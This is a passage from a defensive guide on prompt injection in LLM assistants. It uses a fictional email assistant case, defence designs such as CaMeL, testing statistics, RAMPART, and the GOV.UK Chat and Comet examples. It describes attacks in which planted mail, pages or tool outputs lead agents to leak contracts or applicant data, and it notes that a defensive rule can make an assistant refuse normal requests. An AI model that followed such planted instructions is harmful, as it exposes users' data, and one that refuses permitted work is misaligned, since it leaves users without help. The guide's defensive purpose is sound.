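
Copilot's list had nearly 30 entries, and several covered every service under a domain. The furniture company could allow pictures only from its own server, or show none, since a mail summary rarely needs them. If it does allow links, its code should inspect the finished page, where all links are the same kind of object, however they were written. Before approving an address, someone should check whether the service there will forward requests elsewhere.

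### Checks made on the server

A check is useful only if the attacker cannot skip it. A dishonest user can change code that runs in their browser, or bypass it by sending requests directly to the server.

Eurostar's customer chatbot had this problem. City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* reports that the server properly validated only the latest message in a conversation, even though the chatbot's controls looked strict. The server also did not verify conversation and message identifiers. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that an attacker could extract the chatbot's prompts, steer its answers and run scripts in the chat window. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws, which were familiar website faults that could be fixed without changing the model.

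In Priya's assistant, the server should check the exact recipient address that the mail system will use, immediately before sending. It should also take her identity from her login, never from a name in the model's tool call. Otherwise an injection could request documents by posing as her manager. For a shop's chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest blocking access to other customers' data for the whole session, so that no prompt could retrieve another customer's order.

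### Do people read what they approve?

Several of these repairs end with a question to the user, who may click "yes" without reading it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that people stop reading requests they find annoying. They rely on general research into fatigue and privacy notices. The problem is very likely real, but they did not measure how people respond to an agent's requests, so its size is unknown.

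Careful readers can miss things too. An attacker can have the assistant hide stolen data in invisible characters. A non-programmer may not understand a computer command, and a message is harder to review when a phone reads it aloud.

Asking for approval less often should help. Suppose 50 employees send 1,000 emails a day through the assistant, 30 of them to addresses new to the company. If every email needs approval, each employee gets 20 requests a day on average. If only emails to new addresses need it, each gets about three a week, and each request is about something unusual.

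The company's code should build the approval request from the actual tool call, showing the full address, the attachments and the text with any hidden characters removed. If the model writes the description, an attacker who has fooled the model can make the theft sound routine. The application must also wait for the answer before it acts, which VS Code's file editor did not do.

Beurer-Kellner et al. point out that exempting emails to coworkers from approval would keep data inside the company but would not stop every attack. A planted instruction could make the assistant write to a coworker in Priya's name and ask them to ignore a security alert. A rule about addresses would not catch this, because the recipient is legitimate. The application would have to detect that the message's content came from a stranger.

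### Planning before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that keep untrusted text from influencing decisions about what to do. All of them deliberately give up some flexibility.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through outside content |
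| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools without seeing untrusted text, while another reads that text and has no tools | Falsify what the reading model extracts |
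| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Falsify the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Distort the initial lookup |

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, combines code-then-execute with a record of where each piece of data came from. For Priya's request to summarise her mail and check the supplier's price, the planning model might write a program like this before anyone has fetched a single message:

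```
mail = get_unread_mail()
summary = reader("Summarise these messages", mail)
contract = search_documents("timber contract")
answer = reader("Does the new price match?", mail, contract)
show_user(summary, answer)
```

Here `reader` is the model without tools. The fake delivery notice may well fool it, and Priya would then get a false summary. But the program has no line that sends email, and `reader` cannot add one.

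If Priya also asks for a reply to the supplier, the program will contain a line that sends it, and the attacker can try to change the address or the text. The record of origins is needed here. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL labels each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks those labels against the company's policy. The contract's label might limit it to purchasing staff and that supplier. Text derived from the contract keeps the restriction, so the code would block sending it to a stranger's address, however the address got into the program.

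CaMeL makes these checks as the program runs, so it may not catch a forbidden step near the end until much of the work is done. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program runs. Their system maps every path the program could take and tests the map against rules such as "never isolate a computer without approval". If a path breaks a rule, the system describes that path to the planning model and prompts it for a corrected program. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. The method may reject some safe programs because it simplifies how loops behave.

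### What the separation costs

A planner that cannot see the results of its tool calls cannot adjust to them. It needs the form of each result in advance, and it has to write instructions for anything that might go wrong. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all the attacks in a standard benchmark while keeping "comparable task performance". Tests in 2026 found a larger drop in performance.

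*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, the paper's own competing system, completed 59. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced attack success from 17.5% to 2.5% and completed 27.5% of tasks, while a filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference between CaMeL's and PromptArmor's attack rates may be two attacks.

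SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, and they had a stake in the result. But *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of CaMeL's creators, also found a substantial loss in performance. On professional tasks divided among several agents, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so it may shrink as models get better at planning.

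Better models also reduce CaMeL's measured benefit. In the same study, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show immunity, because the attacks were fixed and an adaptive attacker might do better. The main reason to adopt CaMeL is that the limit it sets does not depend on how the next attack is worded. That matters a good deal for an assistant that can move money, but perhaps not much for one that can only save drafts.

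Less strict designs disrupt ordinary work less. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker that revised its injections. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also disrupted ordinary work the most for four of the five models. Progent and ROPE lowered task completion by at most 7 percentage points. Progent restricts tool calls to those that fit the user's request, and ROPE accepts a sensitive detail, such as a recipient, only if it can trace that detail back to the user. The revised attacks still succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model.

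The furniture company can get some of ROPE's benefit without installing it, because the lasting fix already planned for the email tool uses much the same idea.

These designs rule out some useful functions. Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they left to outside content. The most open kind asks the agent to do whatever a page or message says, such as completing every task on an online to-do list. With no defence, a standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of these cases, compared with 64% or less for more precise requests. A planner that never reads the list cannot plan for the tasks on it, so the strict designs fail at such requests or refuse them. If Priya says "deal with whatever the suppliers want", the application cannot do that while ignoring the instructions in the suppliers' emails.

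For an email assistant, this may not be a great loss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice and order of its actions should depend on what strangers write. The objection is stronger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents of this kind. The planner had to foresee pop-ups, missing buttons and failed clicks, and its average program contained about 40 branches. On 109 tasks that an unprotected agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete, the protected version completed only 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five. A user who has to supervise five attempts might prefer to do the task by hand. The protected version also used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected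 agent.

### Leaks through permitted channels

An injection can also misuse an action that the rules allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a company permits outgoing email, an injection can still send sensitive data in a plausible-looking message. Separating the planner from untrusted text does not prevent this on its own, because the attacker only has to influence the wording of an email the program was already going to send.

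Agents that use a screen have a similar weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. A program for visiting a website usually includes a step for closing a cookie notice. The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it, as the program allowed, and went to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using another model as a check, but versions of the attack got past both defenses.

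Protection can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent treated the result as untrusted data, but pasted it into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

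The repair gives each request two fields, one for instructions and one for data, and ordinary code keeps anything derived from a tool's output out of the instructions field. In a larger test, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero when the fields were also separated. Separating them lowered completion of the professional tasks by another 3.2 points on average. If a company connects its assistant to a supplier's agent, both sides would need to keep the fields separate.

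The furniture company permits its assistant to email known suppliers, and the head of purchasing has already accepted the risk that someone takes over a supplier's mailbox. The developers can still reduce that risk. When the assistant prepares a reply to a supplier, the code can restrict its document search to that supplier's files and stop it from reading other mail. An attacker in the timber supplier's mailbox could then obtain the timber contract, which is probably in that mailbox already, but not the prices the company pays other suppliers.

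## How do the teams know that a fix worked?

The furniture company's developers have repaired the filter, the system prompt and the email tool. The tester sends the fake delivery notice again. Priya asks for her summary, and this time the contract stays inside the company.

That proves very little, because the attack originally worked in three attempts out of ten, so a single attempt would probably have failed before the repairs too. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares tests of AI agents to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next although nobody has changed the software. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI red team, told IT Brew that an agent may refuse an attack twice and comply the third time, and that attackers will keep trying.

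The replay also tests only one wording of the attack. The bank engineers' fix, which blocked a single word, would have passed a replay, but a synonym got past it. The replay leaves out Priya's ordinary work too. An assistant that never sent email would resist every attack on this ticket, but nobody would want to use it.

In the timber contract case, the new rule about recipients means the email cannot reach a stranger without Priya's approval, even if the notice fools the model. A replay that only checks the attacker's mailbox therefore cannot show whether the filter or the system prompt worked. On every run, the tester should record whether the model asked to send the contract and whether an email left.

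### The retest in order

A sensible retest starts with the quickest checks, so that if one fails, the developers can return to the fix before anyone has spent a day on the slower ones.

1. **The original attack, repeated.** The tester uses the same email, request and settings, and starts a new conversation for each run so that an earlier refusal cannot influence the next one.
2. **Variants.** The tester rewords the notice, translates it, moves the instruction into plain view or an attachment, and asks for a different document.
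3. **Attacks kept from the developers.** The tester wrote these before the repair and never showed them to anyone who worked on it.
4. **A fresh adaptive attempt.** The tester studies how the repaired assistant responds and designs new attacks against it.
5. **Ordinary tasks.** Priya's colleagues supply normal requests, including some that resemble attacks, such as a supplier's email asking her to return a signed form by Friday.

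Software can produce many of the variants. In Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*, Siva Kumar said that Microsoft's incident team took one reported vulnerability, generated 100 variants of it and tested the repairs against them all. He said this reduced weeks of expert work to hours, but did not say how many variants the repairs stopped.

The fourth step is the easiest to skip, and doing so can make a result very misleading. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against it on a random selection of tasks in a simulated workplace, and tested them on tasks they had set aside. The strongest old attack succeeded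 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank.

That model is now old, and some current models are much more resistant. But CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and that at least one attack succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. A tester who can collect only a few attacks should probably take them from tests of the most resistant models.

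Testing ordinary tasks matters most after a change to the system prompt. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested command-line agents on the same tasks with and without planted instructions. Stricter instructions in the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on a group of cases where attacks often succeeded. The effect on ordinary work varied by model, so the furniture company cannot assume that wording found harmless on another model will be harmless on the one it uses.

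### What a run of failed attacks can show

Suppose the tester repeats the original attack 20 times and it never works. Its true success rate could still be well above zero. If that rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have been less than 5% likely. For large *n* the bound is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

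| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | The 3/*n* shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Twenty clean runs are therefore consistent with an attack that still works about one time in seven. After 300 clean runs, the tester can say that the attack probably works less than 1% of the time. If the attack succeeds in one of the 300 runs, that upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

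Even 1% may be too high. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

An attacker could make those 100 tries by sending two emails to each of 50 employees. The tries might not be independent, since an employee who notices something odd may warn the others, but the company would be unwise to count on that.

The bound also assumes that the team chooses the number of runs in advance and accepts the result. Programmers often rerun a flaky test until it passes, but doing that here makes an incomplete fix more likely to pass. Suppose an attack still works 10% of the time. It has a 12% chance of failing every time in a batch of 20 runs. If the developers run up to five batches and stop at the first one with no successful attacks, their chance of getting such a batch rises to 48%.

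CAISI tested attacks with five harmful goals, such as emailing a login code to a stranger. Trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance of succeeding on each try, nearly all would have succeeded at least once in 25 tries. The chance of success evidently varied widely between attacks, so an average over many attacks is a poor guide to any particular one.

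### Attacks that nobody tried

A clean result applies only to what the tester ran. Three hundred copies of the delivery notice give a bound on that attack's success rate with that day's model and Priya's usual request, but not on the success rate of a fake invoice.

Spreading the runs over several wordings helps, but the 1% bound then applies only to the average success rate across those wordings. If the tester writes 20 variants and runs each 15 times, with no success in the 300 runs, the upper bound for any single variant is 18%, because it has had only 15 runs. The tester has also tried only 20 of all the possible wordings, so the upper bound on the share that would work would be 14% even if 15 runs were enough to show for certain whether a wording works.

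That 14% is still too generous, because it treats the variants as a random sample of what attackers will send. Nobody knows how to draw such a sample, and a real attacker keeps trying new wordings until one works. This is why Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded where fixed ones had failed, and why no number of clean replays can replace the fourth step. The tester should report the result of that step with the effort behind it, such as "two days, 400 attempts, with access to the logs", rather than as a percentage, so that the team can compare that effort with an attacker's.

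### Findings as tests that run on every change

A developer may later undo a fix while tidying the code, so teams keep each finding as a regression test, which they rerun after every change to check that the old fault has not returned. In May 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* announced RAMPART, an open-source framework for such tests. It works inside pytest, a common program for testing Python code, so a company can automatically test each proposed change and reject any that fail. RAMPART's most developed part covers indirect injection.

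Microsoft's guide *XPIA*, named after the company's term for that kind of attack, sets out the stages of a test. For the timber contract, the stages would be as follows.

1. Plant the delivery notice in a test mailbox.
2. Wait until the assistant can find it, since a search index may take time to update.
3. Send an innocent request, such as one for a summary of unread mail.
4. Check what the assistant did.
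5. Remove the notice, even if the test has crashed.

The developers write an adapter, a short piece of code that connects RAMPART to the assistant and passes back the assistant's replies and tool calls. They also choose an evaluator, which checks whether the attack worked. According to Microsoft's *Authoring Tests*, the evaluator can look for a particular tool call, a pattern in the reply, or an outside effect such as a web request.

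The choice matters for the timber contract. An evaluator that checks for a call to the email tool will count an attack as successful whenever the notice gets the model to make that call, even if the code then blocks the email. If the evaluator checks whether an email was sent, the attack counts only when the code fails too. The company needs to test for both separately, because a failure in the model and a failure in the code need different repairs.

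An adapter may also miss tool calls. If it reports only the assistant's text, RAMPART changes a "safe" verdict to "undetermined", because the assistant may have used a tool that the adapter didn't report. Microsoft's *Overview* describes a second kind of test for ordinary work, called a probe, which passes only if the assistant does something it should. A probe could check that Priya can still reply to the timber supplier.

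Microsoft wants the engineers who build the application to write these tests, run them and treat a failure like any other bug. When they add a tool, they can add its safety test in the same proposed change. The red team contributes the findings. This could help with the neglected faults that van der Maden and colleagues heard about, because a failing test that blocks a release is harder to ignore than a paragraph in a report. But engineers who write all the tests will mostly test what they have already thought of, so the tester still needs their own attacks.

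### How many failures should a test allow?

RAMPART can repeat a test and apply a pass threshold. The announcement gives the example of an action that must be safe "in at least 80 percent of runs". The software is stricter. Microsoft's *pytest Integration* states that any unsafe run fails the whole group, and the source code in Microsoft's *API Reference* passes a group only if no run was unsafe and the share of safe runs reaches the threshold. With ten runs and an 80% threshold, a group with eight safe runs and two crashes passes, but a group with nine safe runs and one leak fails.

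The difference is large, as the binomial formula shows for a group of ten runs.

| True success rate of the attack | Chance of passing if 8 safe runs are enough | Chance of passing if no run may be unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (the timber contract before the repair) | 38% | 3% |
| 10% | 93% | 35% |
| 1% | Over 99% | 90% |

Under the looser rule, the assistant would have had more than a one-in-three chance of passing without any repair. The strict rule is better when the risk is stolen contracts.

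However, if an attack still fools the model 1% of the time, a strict test that allows no tool call in ten runs will fail on about one code change in ten, usually for reasons unrelated to the change. With 50 such tests, almost every change would fail, and developers would soon start ignoring the results or deleting the tests. The company could let the strict test block releases only when an email is actually sent. It could also track how often the model is fooled and set an alarm for when that rate rises.

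### Testing a rule and testing a model

The developers don't need any of these statistics to test the rule about recipients. They can rerun the script that exposed the missing rule, and the email tool should now refuse every time. The test takes a fraction of a second and has no model fees, so they can run it on every change.

The test needs well-chosen inputs. Only an outside address containing a trusted name would have exposed the flaw in VS Code's old address check. For the email tool, the developers should try an address that looks like a supplier's, a stranger's address in the blind-copy field, and a mailing list that includes outsiders. They can also have a program generate thousands of addresses and check that no email goes to an address outside the approved list. This is property-based testing, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends as a starting point for testing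 agents because it checks a general condition instead of one exact output.

Even a carefully designed test of the model's behaviour produces only an estimate, and a good estimate takes many runs. If the company stores 40 attacks and runs each 300 times, every retest takes 12,000 runs of the whole assistant. The team could reasonably run each attack ten times after ordinary code changes and save the full 12,000 runs for a new model or a major release.

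Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs needed. The software checks the results after each run and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way, so a badly broken version fails within a few runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports that this took 78% fewer runs than testing with a fixed number of runs, in experiments with five models and three scenarios. Those experiments tested agents' general behaviour, and the reduction could well be smaller for attacks that rarely succeed, because only a long series of failed attempts can show that an attack's success rate is low.

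The same paper suggests reusing recorded sessions, which needs no new model calls. The furniture company could run last month's tool calls through a revised email tool to see which ones the tool would block. Those records would not show how a new model would respond to the same emails.

### When to test again

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes automatically running a fixed set of tests, some based on earlier failures, whenever the model, the prompts, the application's search ranking or a large part of its documents changes. The email assistant needs a slightly longer list of changes that trigger the tests.

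| Change | What it could undo |
|---|---|
| Edited system prompt | A defensive rule may lose its effect, or the assistant may start refusing normal requests |
| New tool or wider permission | Data may have another way out, such as a calendar invitation to an outsider |
| New filter or threshold | Old attacks may get through, or more legitimate mail may not |
| New source of documents | The filter may meet formats it has never handled |
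| New model version | The model may follow planted instructions more often, or less |

A company has the least control over the last row. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns questions into database queries. Its prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, but the same prompts passed only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. Rewriting the prompts raised the GPT-4.1 pass rate to 100%. Tursio had to switch models because OpenAI was retiring the old ones, in one case with only three months' notice.

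Those tests covered ordinary work, but resistance to attack can also change, sometimes for the worse. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, then 8.19% after a minor update to Fable 5. Part of the change came from how often the model refused to answer at all, but simple persuasion also worked better on the requests it did answer. These figures are for jailbreaks and would be different for planted emails, but the study suggests that teams should retest even when an update looks small.

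A supplier may also change its service without announcing a new version. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a test for safe handling of special characters. The researchers suspect a silent change to the service, but their study was small and manual, and randomness could explain a single failure equally well. A company can guard against both by running its stored attacks on a schedule, such as every night, as well as after its own changes.

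Comparing total scores can hide a change. *RADE* (2026) recommends counting the requests for which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, refusing or taking an action. Suppose the old and new versions each handle 480 of 500 stored requests correctly. If 12 requests went from right to wrong and another 12 from wrong to right, the totals are equal, but 24 outcomes (4.8%) have changed. Someone should read the 12 new failures. Because models vary from run to run, the team should first run the old version twice and count how many outcomes differ.

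*RADE* also advises testing each update on new requests as well as stored ones. Its count doesn't detect when an answer gets worse if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, if Priya's summary now includes a false claim from a planted email, the outcome is still "summary".

### Building the tests and the prompt together

A stored test set is only useful if people keep adding to it, and many teams do not. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build LLM applications. The practitioners often kept their test cases only as a list in a shared document. One team's three developers spent an hour or two trying about 100 queries, and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. Another team could arrange a proper human review only about once a month.

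Lee and Kahng built a system for developing a prompt and its tests together. The system generates inputs that the current prompt may handle badly. When users mark a response as wrong, they write down why, and the system generates three similar cases to check whether the reason applies more widely. It then suggests a change to the prompt and reruns every stored case on the old and new versions. An AI judge grades the new responses, and users can correct its grades.

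Sixteen people, recruited through university mailing lists in South Korea, tried both this system and a plain prompt editor where they had to think of test cases themselves. They wrote prompts for moderating comments on a campus forum and a restaurant review site, with up to ten minutes for each. Afterwards they labelled 20 real comments they had not used while writing, and the researchers checked how well each prompt reproduced the labels.

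| Average per participant | Plain editor | Growing test set |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the prompt | 3.88 | 4.31 |
| Stored test cases | 7.94 | 14.19 |
| Agreement with the participant's own labels (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

The difference in the number of versions could easily be due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. The stored cases were also more useful. Participants marked 52% of them as failures at least once, compared with 27% of those in the plain editor.

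It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the growing test set, because the system also suggested wording for the prompt. Some evidence comes from a simulation with fixed moderation rules, in which one round of revision raised accuracy on the unseen comments from 0.403 to 0.502 with the full method, but only to 0.428 without the written reasons and similar cases. In a separate simulation of eight rounds, most of the gain came in the first round, and accuracy levelled off at about 0.59.

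The study did not involve prompt injection, and people who write rude restaurant reviews don't study the filter to defeat it. The method should still suit the parts of an assistant that depend on judgement, such as deciding when a summary may repeat a supplier's request. For the timber contract, the written reason would be "the assistant sent mail that Priya had not asked for", and the similar cases would be other documents and other senders. The reason and the similar cases are much more useful to the next developer than a stored email with no explanation.

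One participant said the test set keeps growing and wanted to hide cases whose results no longer changed. A team can run these cases less often, but deleting them would be a mistake because a new model may bring back an old failure. Another concern was that users might leave all the judging to the AI.

### Tuning to the stored tests

Developers see the stored attacks every day and adjust the prompt and filter until every attack fails. Eventually a perfect score may mean only that the assistant handles those particular attacks. Retraining a model on a narrow set of attacks can cause the same problem.

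Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much testing a filter on examples from the same sources as its training data can inflate its score. He trained classifiers to recognise malicious prompts, using 18 collections of attacks and harmless text. The usual test holds back some examples from each collection. Fomin also ran a test that held back whole collections, so that the classifier was tested on sources absent from its training data. He scored both tests by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random attack above a random harmless text. The usual test gave scores 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher.

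The classifiers had partly learned to recognise which collection a text came from. Between 28% and 44% of the features they relied on most were shortcuts of this kind, and a separate classifier could identify the collection 96.6% of the time. If nearly all of one collection is malicious, a classifier can use its style to detect attacks, but that doesn't help when an attacker writes in another style. Several standard remedies, including training on altered examples, did not close the gap.

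Harmless examples can be unrepresentative too. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested injection detectors on text in unfamiliar layouts, such as text wrapped in the structured format that tools return or buried in a longer passage. These layouts mainly caused more false alarms. The furniture company's ordinary tasks should therefore include real invoices, forwarded threads and spreadsheet exports, not just the tidy messages a developer would invent. Tripathi and colleagues similarly found that their regression tests protected only existing uses, so they drew up another 110 questions based on hundreds of customers' workloads before the next change of model.

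The attacks kept from the developers are the main protection, provided they stay secret. When one of them succeeds, the developers need the full trace to repair the fault. That attack then joins the stored tests, and the tester has to write a replacement. Even a pass or fail result reveals something about the secret attacks if the developers ask for it after every small edit, so the tester should run the secret set only when a repair is ready for release.

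Fomin's result also suggests how to choose that set. If the tester writes 40 versions of the delivery notice and holds back ten at random, then once the developers have fixed the application against the other 30, it will probably resist those ten too, because all the versions are so similar. The tester would learn more by holding back a whole kind of attack, such as everything that arrives in a PDF, or by asking a colleague who has never seen the delivery notice to write the secret set.

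## What happened when real products went through several rounds?

The furniture company is fictional, and real organisations seldom publish what their testers found, what the developers changed and whether the changes worked. Two products are documented well enough to follow through several rounds. GOV.UK Chat is the British government's assistant for questions about public services. Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with a built-in assistant that can act for the user.

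### GOV.UK Chat gets a filter

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built its first prototype of the assistant in July 2023. For each question, the assistant finds relevant passages in published GOV.UK pages and passes them to a model, which writes an answer from them. The first model was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes five phases of trials. The first three took place inside government and included a red-teaming exercise, in which colleagues tried to break the system. A dozen users tried it next, followed by 1,000 invited users. When a reader asked in the comments how the team had responded to attempts to break it, Matthew Gregory, the lead data scientist, replied that the model had been "quite robust", but that the team had seen some exploits and created safeguards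 against them. He did not describe the exploits or mention a retest.

By July 2024, red teaming had exposed several problems that the team did not think it could fix by changing the prompt. The team decided to add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it, and recorded the decision in *Output guardrails* (2024). The team considered three designs.

| Design | Advantages | Drawbacks |
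|---|---|---|
| A separate model call for each rule | Easy to see which rule an answer broke, and each rule can use a different model | Slower, more expensive and more likely to hit the supplier's usage limits |
| One call that checks every rule | Faster and cheaper | Harder to see why it blocked an answer, and a complicated prompt may fail |
| A model fine-tuned on example answers | Accurate and tailored to the task | Needs a large training set, retraining and extra spending on each call |

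The team chose a single call to OpenAI's GPT-4o because this design had done well in accuracy tests and the team had a deadline for its next pilot. It did only preliminary work on fine-tuning and, according to the record, would have no proper evidence for comparing the two approaches.

The team also chose to show users one general message when the filter blocked an answer, rather than a message that named the broken rule. The record doesn't include a reason, but a general message gives attackers less help with their next attempt, though it also gives honest users less help.

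The team worried more about blocking good answers than about missing bad ones. False positives would make the assistant less useful, while misses were acceptable in a closed pilot, according to the record. Accepting this residual risk was sensible because the decision explicitly depended on the pilot being closed. The team would have to reconsider it once the assistant was open to everyone.

### Public code, private prompts

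The next pilot began on the web in November 2024. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) says that the team had strengthened its filters in response to testing, and admits that people might still manage to jailbreak the assistant. The team had worked with AISI and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, another government team. AISI belongs to the same department as GDS, so its testers were outside the product team but not entirely independent of it.

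The British government expects its digital services to publish new source code. In January 2025 the GOV.UK Chat team decided to publish most of its code but keep the prompts in a private package. According to *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), jailbreak tests had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The prompts also contained inflammatory language as examples of how the assistant should not behave, which could have embarrassed GDS.

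Keeping the prompts private probably makes repairs slower. Developers have to download a second repository and keep it in sync with the public one, and the team expected prompt changes to become harder to make and test. The team also had to remove the prompts from the code's version history, because deleting a file leaves the old versions there. A company that might publish its code could avoid much of this work by keeping its prompts separate from the start.

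By October 2025 the assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from GDS's parent department, DSIT, reports two sets of jailbreak tests, one by AISI and one in an IT Health Check, a government security assessment completed that September. Both groups of testers found the assistant resilient overall but noted that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail. The record gives no success rates, so readers cannot compare these results with earlier ones.

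The team's documentation from April 2026, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, describes one filter before the model and another after it. The first gives each question a pass or fail for jailbreaking. The second checks the answer against a numbered list of rules and returns the numbers of any it broke, so developers can see why an answer was blocked. This removes much of the main drawback of the single-call design. Developers can also copy the filter's prompt into a testing tool and ask the model for its reasons, although the reasons a model gives are not always what caused its verdict.

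### What 508 blocked attempts can show

Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (March 2026) reports that users made 508 attempts to jailbreak the chatbot across two pilots, and that its filters stopped them all. In the web pilot, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions, and in a four-week trial in the GOV.UK app, 641 people asked another 2,670. If each attempt was a single question, about 1.9% of all questions were attempted jailbreaks.

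This is a good result, but the count can include only the attempts that the team detected, and the team does not explain how it detected them. If it counted the questions that its input filter rejected, a jailbreak that fooled the filter would be missing from both the attempts and the successes. If another 20 attempts had gone undetected and five of them had worked, the team would still have reported 508 attempts and no successes.

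The staff did read some conversations. In the web pilot they reviewed and scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers, about 4.5% of the total. If they had picked these at random and the pilot had contained five successful jailbreaks, the chance of finding at least one would have been

1 − (1 − 0.045)⁵ ≈ 21%.

Automated monitoring also flagged possible problems for staff to check, which should have improved those odds. The team could improve them further by having people attack the live assistant without telling the monitoring staff, then counting how many attacks appeared in the records.

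GOV.UK Chat is also easier to defend than Priya's assistant. It answers only from GOV.UK pages, so an outsider would have to get a planted instruction published there, and most attackers have to type their text into the chat themselves. Because it takes no actions for users, a successful jailbreak would mostly give the attacker an offensive or misleading answer, and perhaps lead to embarrassing news coverage.

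The filters have a drawback that the team did not mention in 2024. Answers take an average of 10.7 seconds, and users liked a version that displayed the first part while the model was still writing the rest. To offer this, the team would have to redesign some of its filters, which it describes as a substantial job. The pilot report gives an answer rate of 88% for questions within the assistant's scope, but no figure for good answers wrongly blocked, which was the team's main worry when it added the output filter.

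In May 2026, the Government Digital Service (GDS) team wrote in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the assistant covers hundreds of thousands of pages, so "we cannot make ad-hoc fixes to the product targeted at specific queries". The team was writing about questions in general, not attacks, but the same rule would have stopped the bank's engineers from blocking a single word. By then, GDS was opening the assistant to all users of the GOV.UK app and planned to start testing it across the website later that year.

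### Comet before its launch

Comet's assistant can read the page the user is viewing, search the browsing history, open other sites, click and type. It works inside the user's browser, so it can reach any account where the user is logged in. Instructions on a stranger's web page might therefore lead it to open the user's email.

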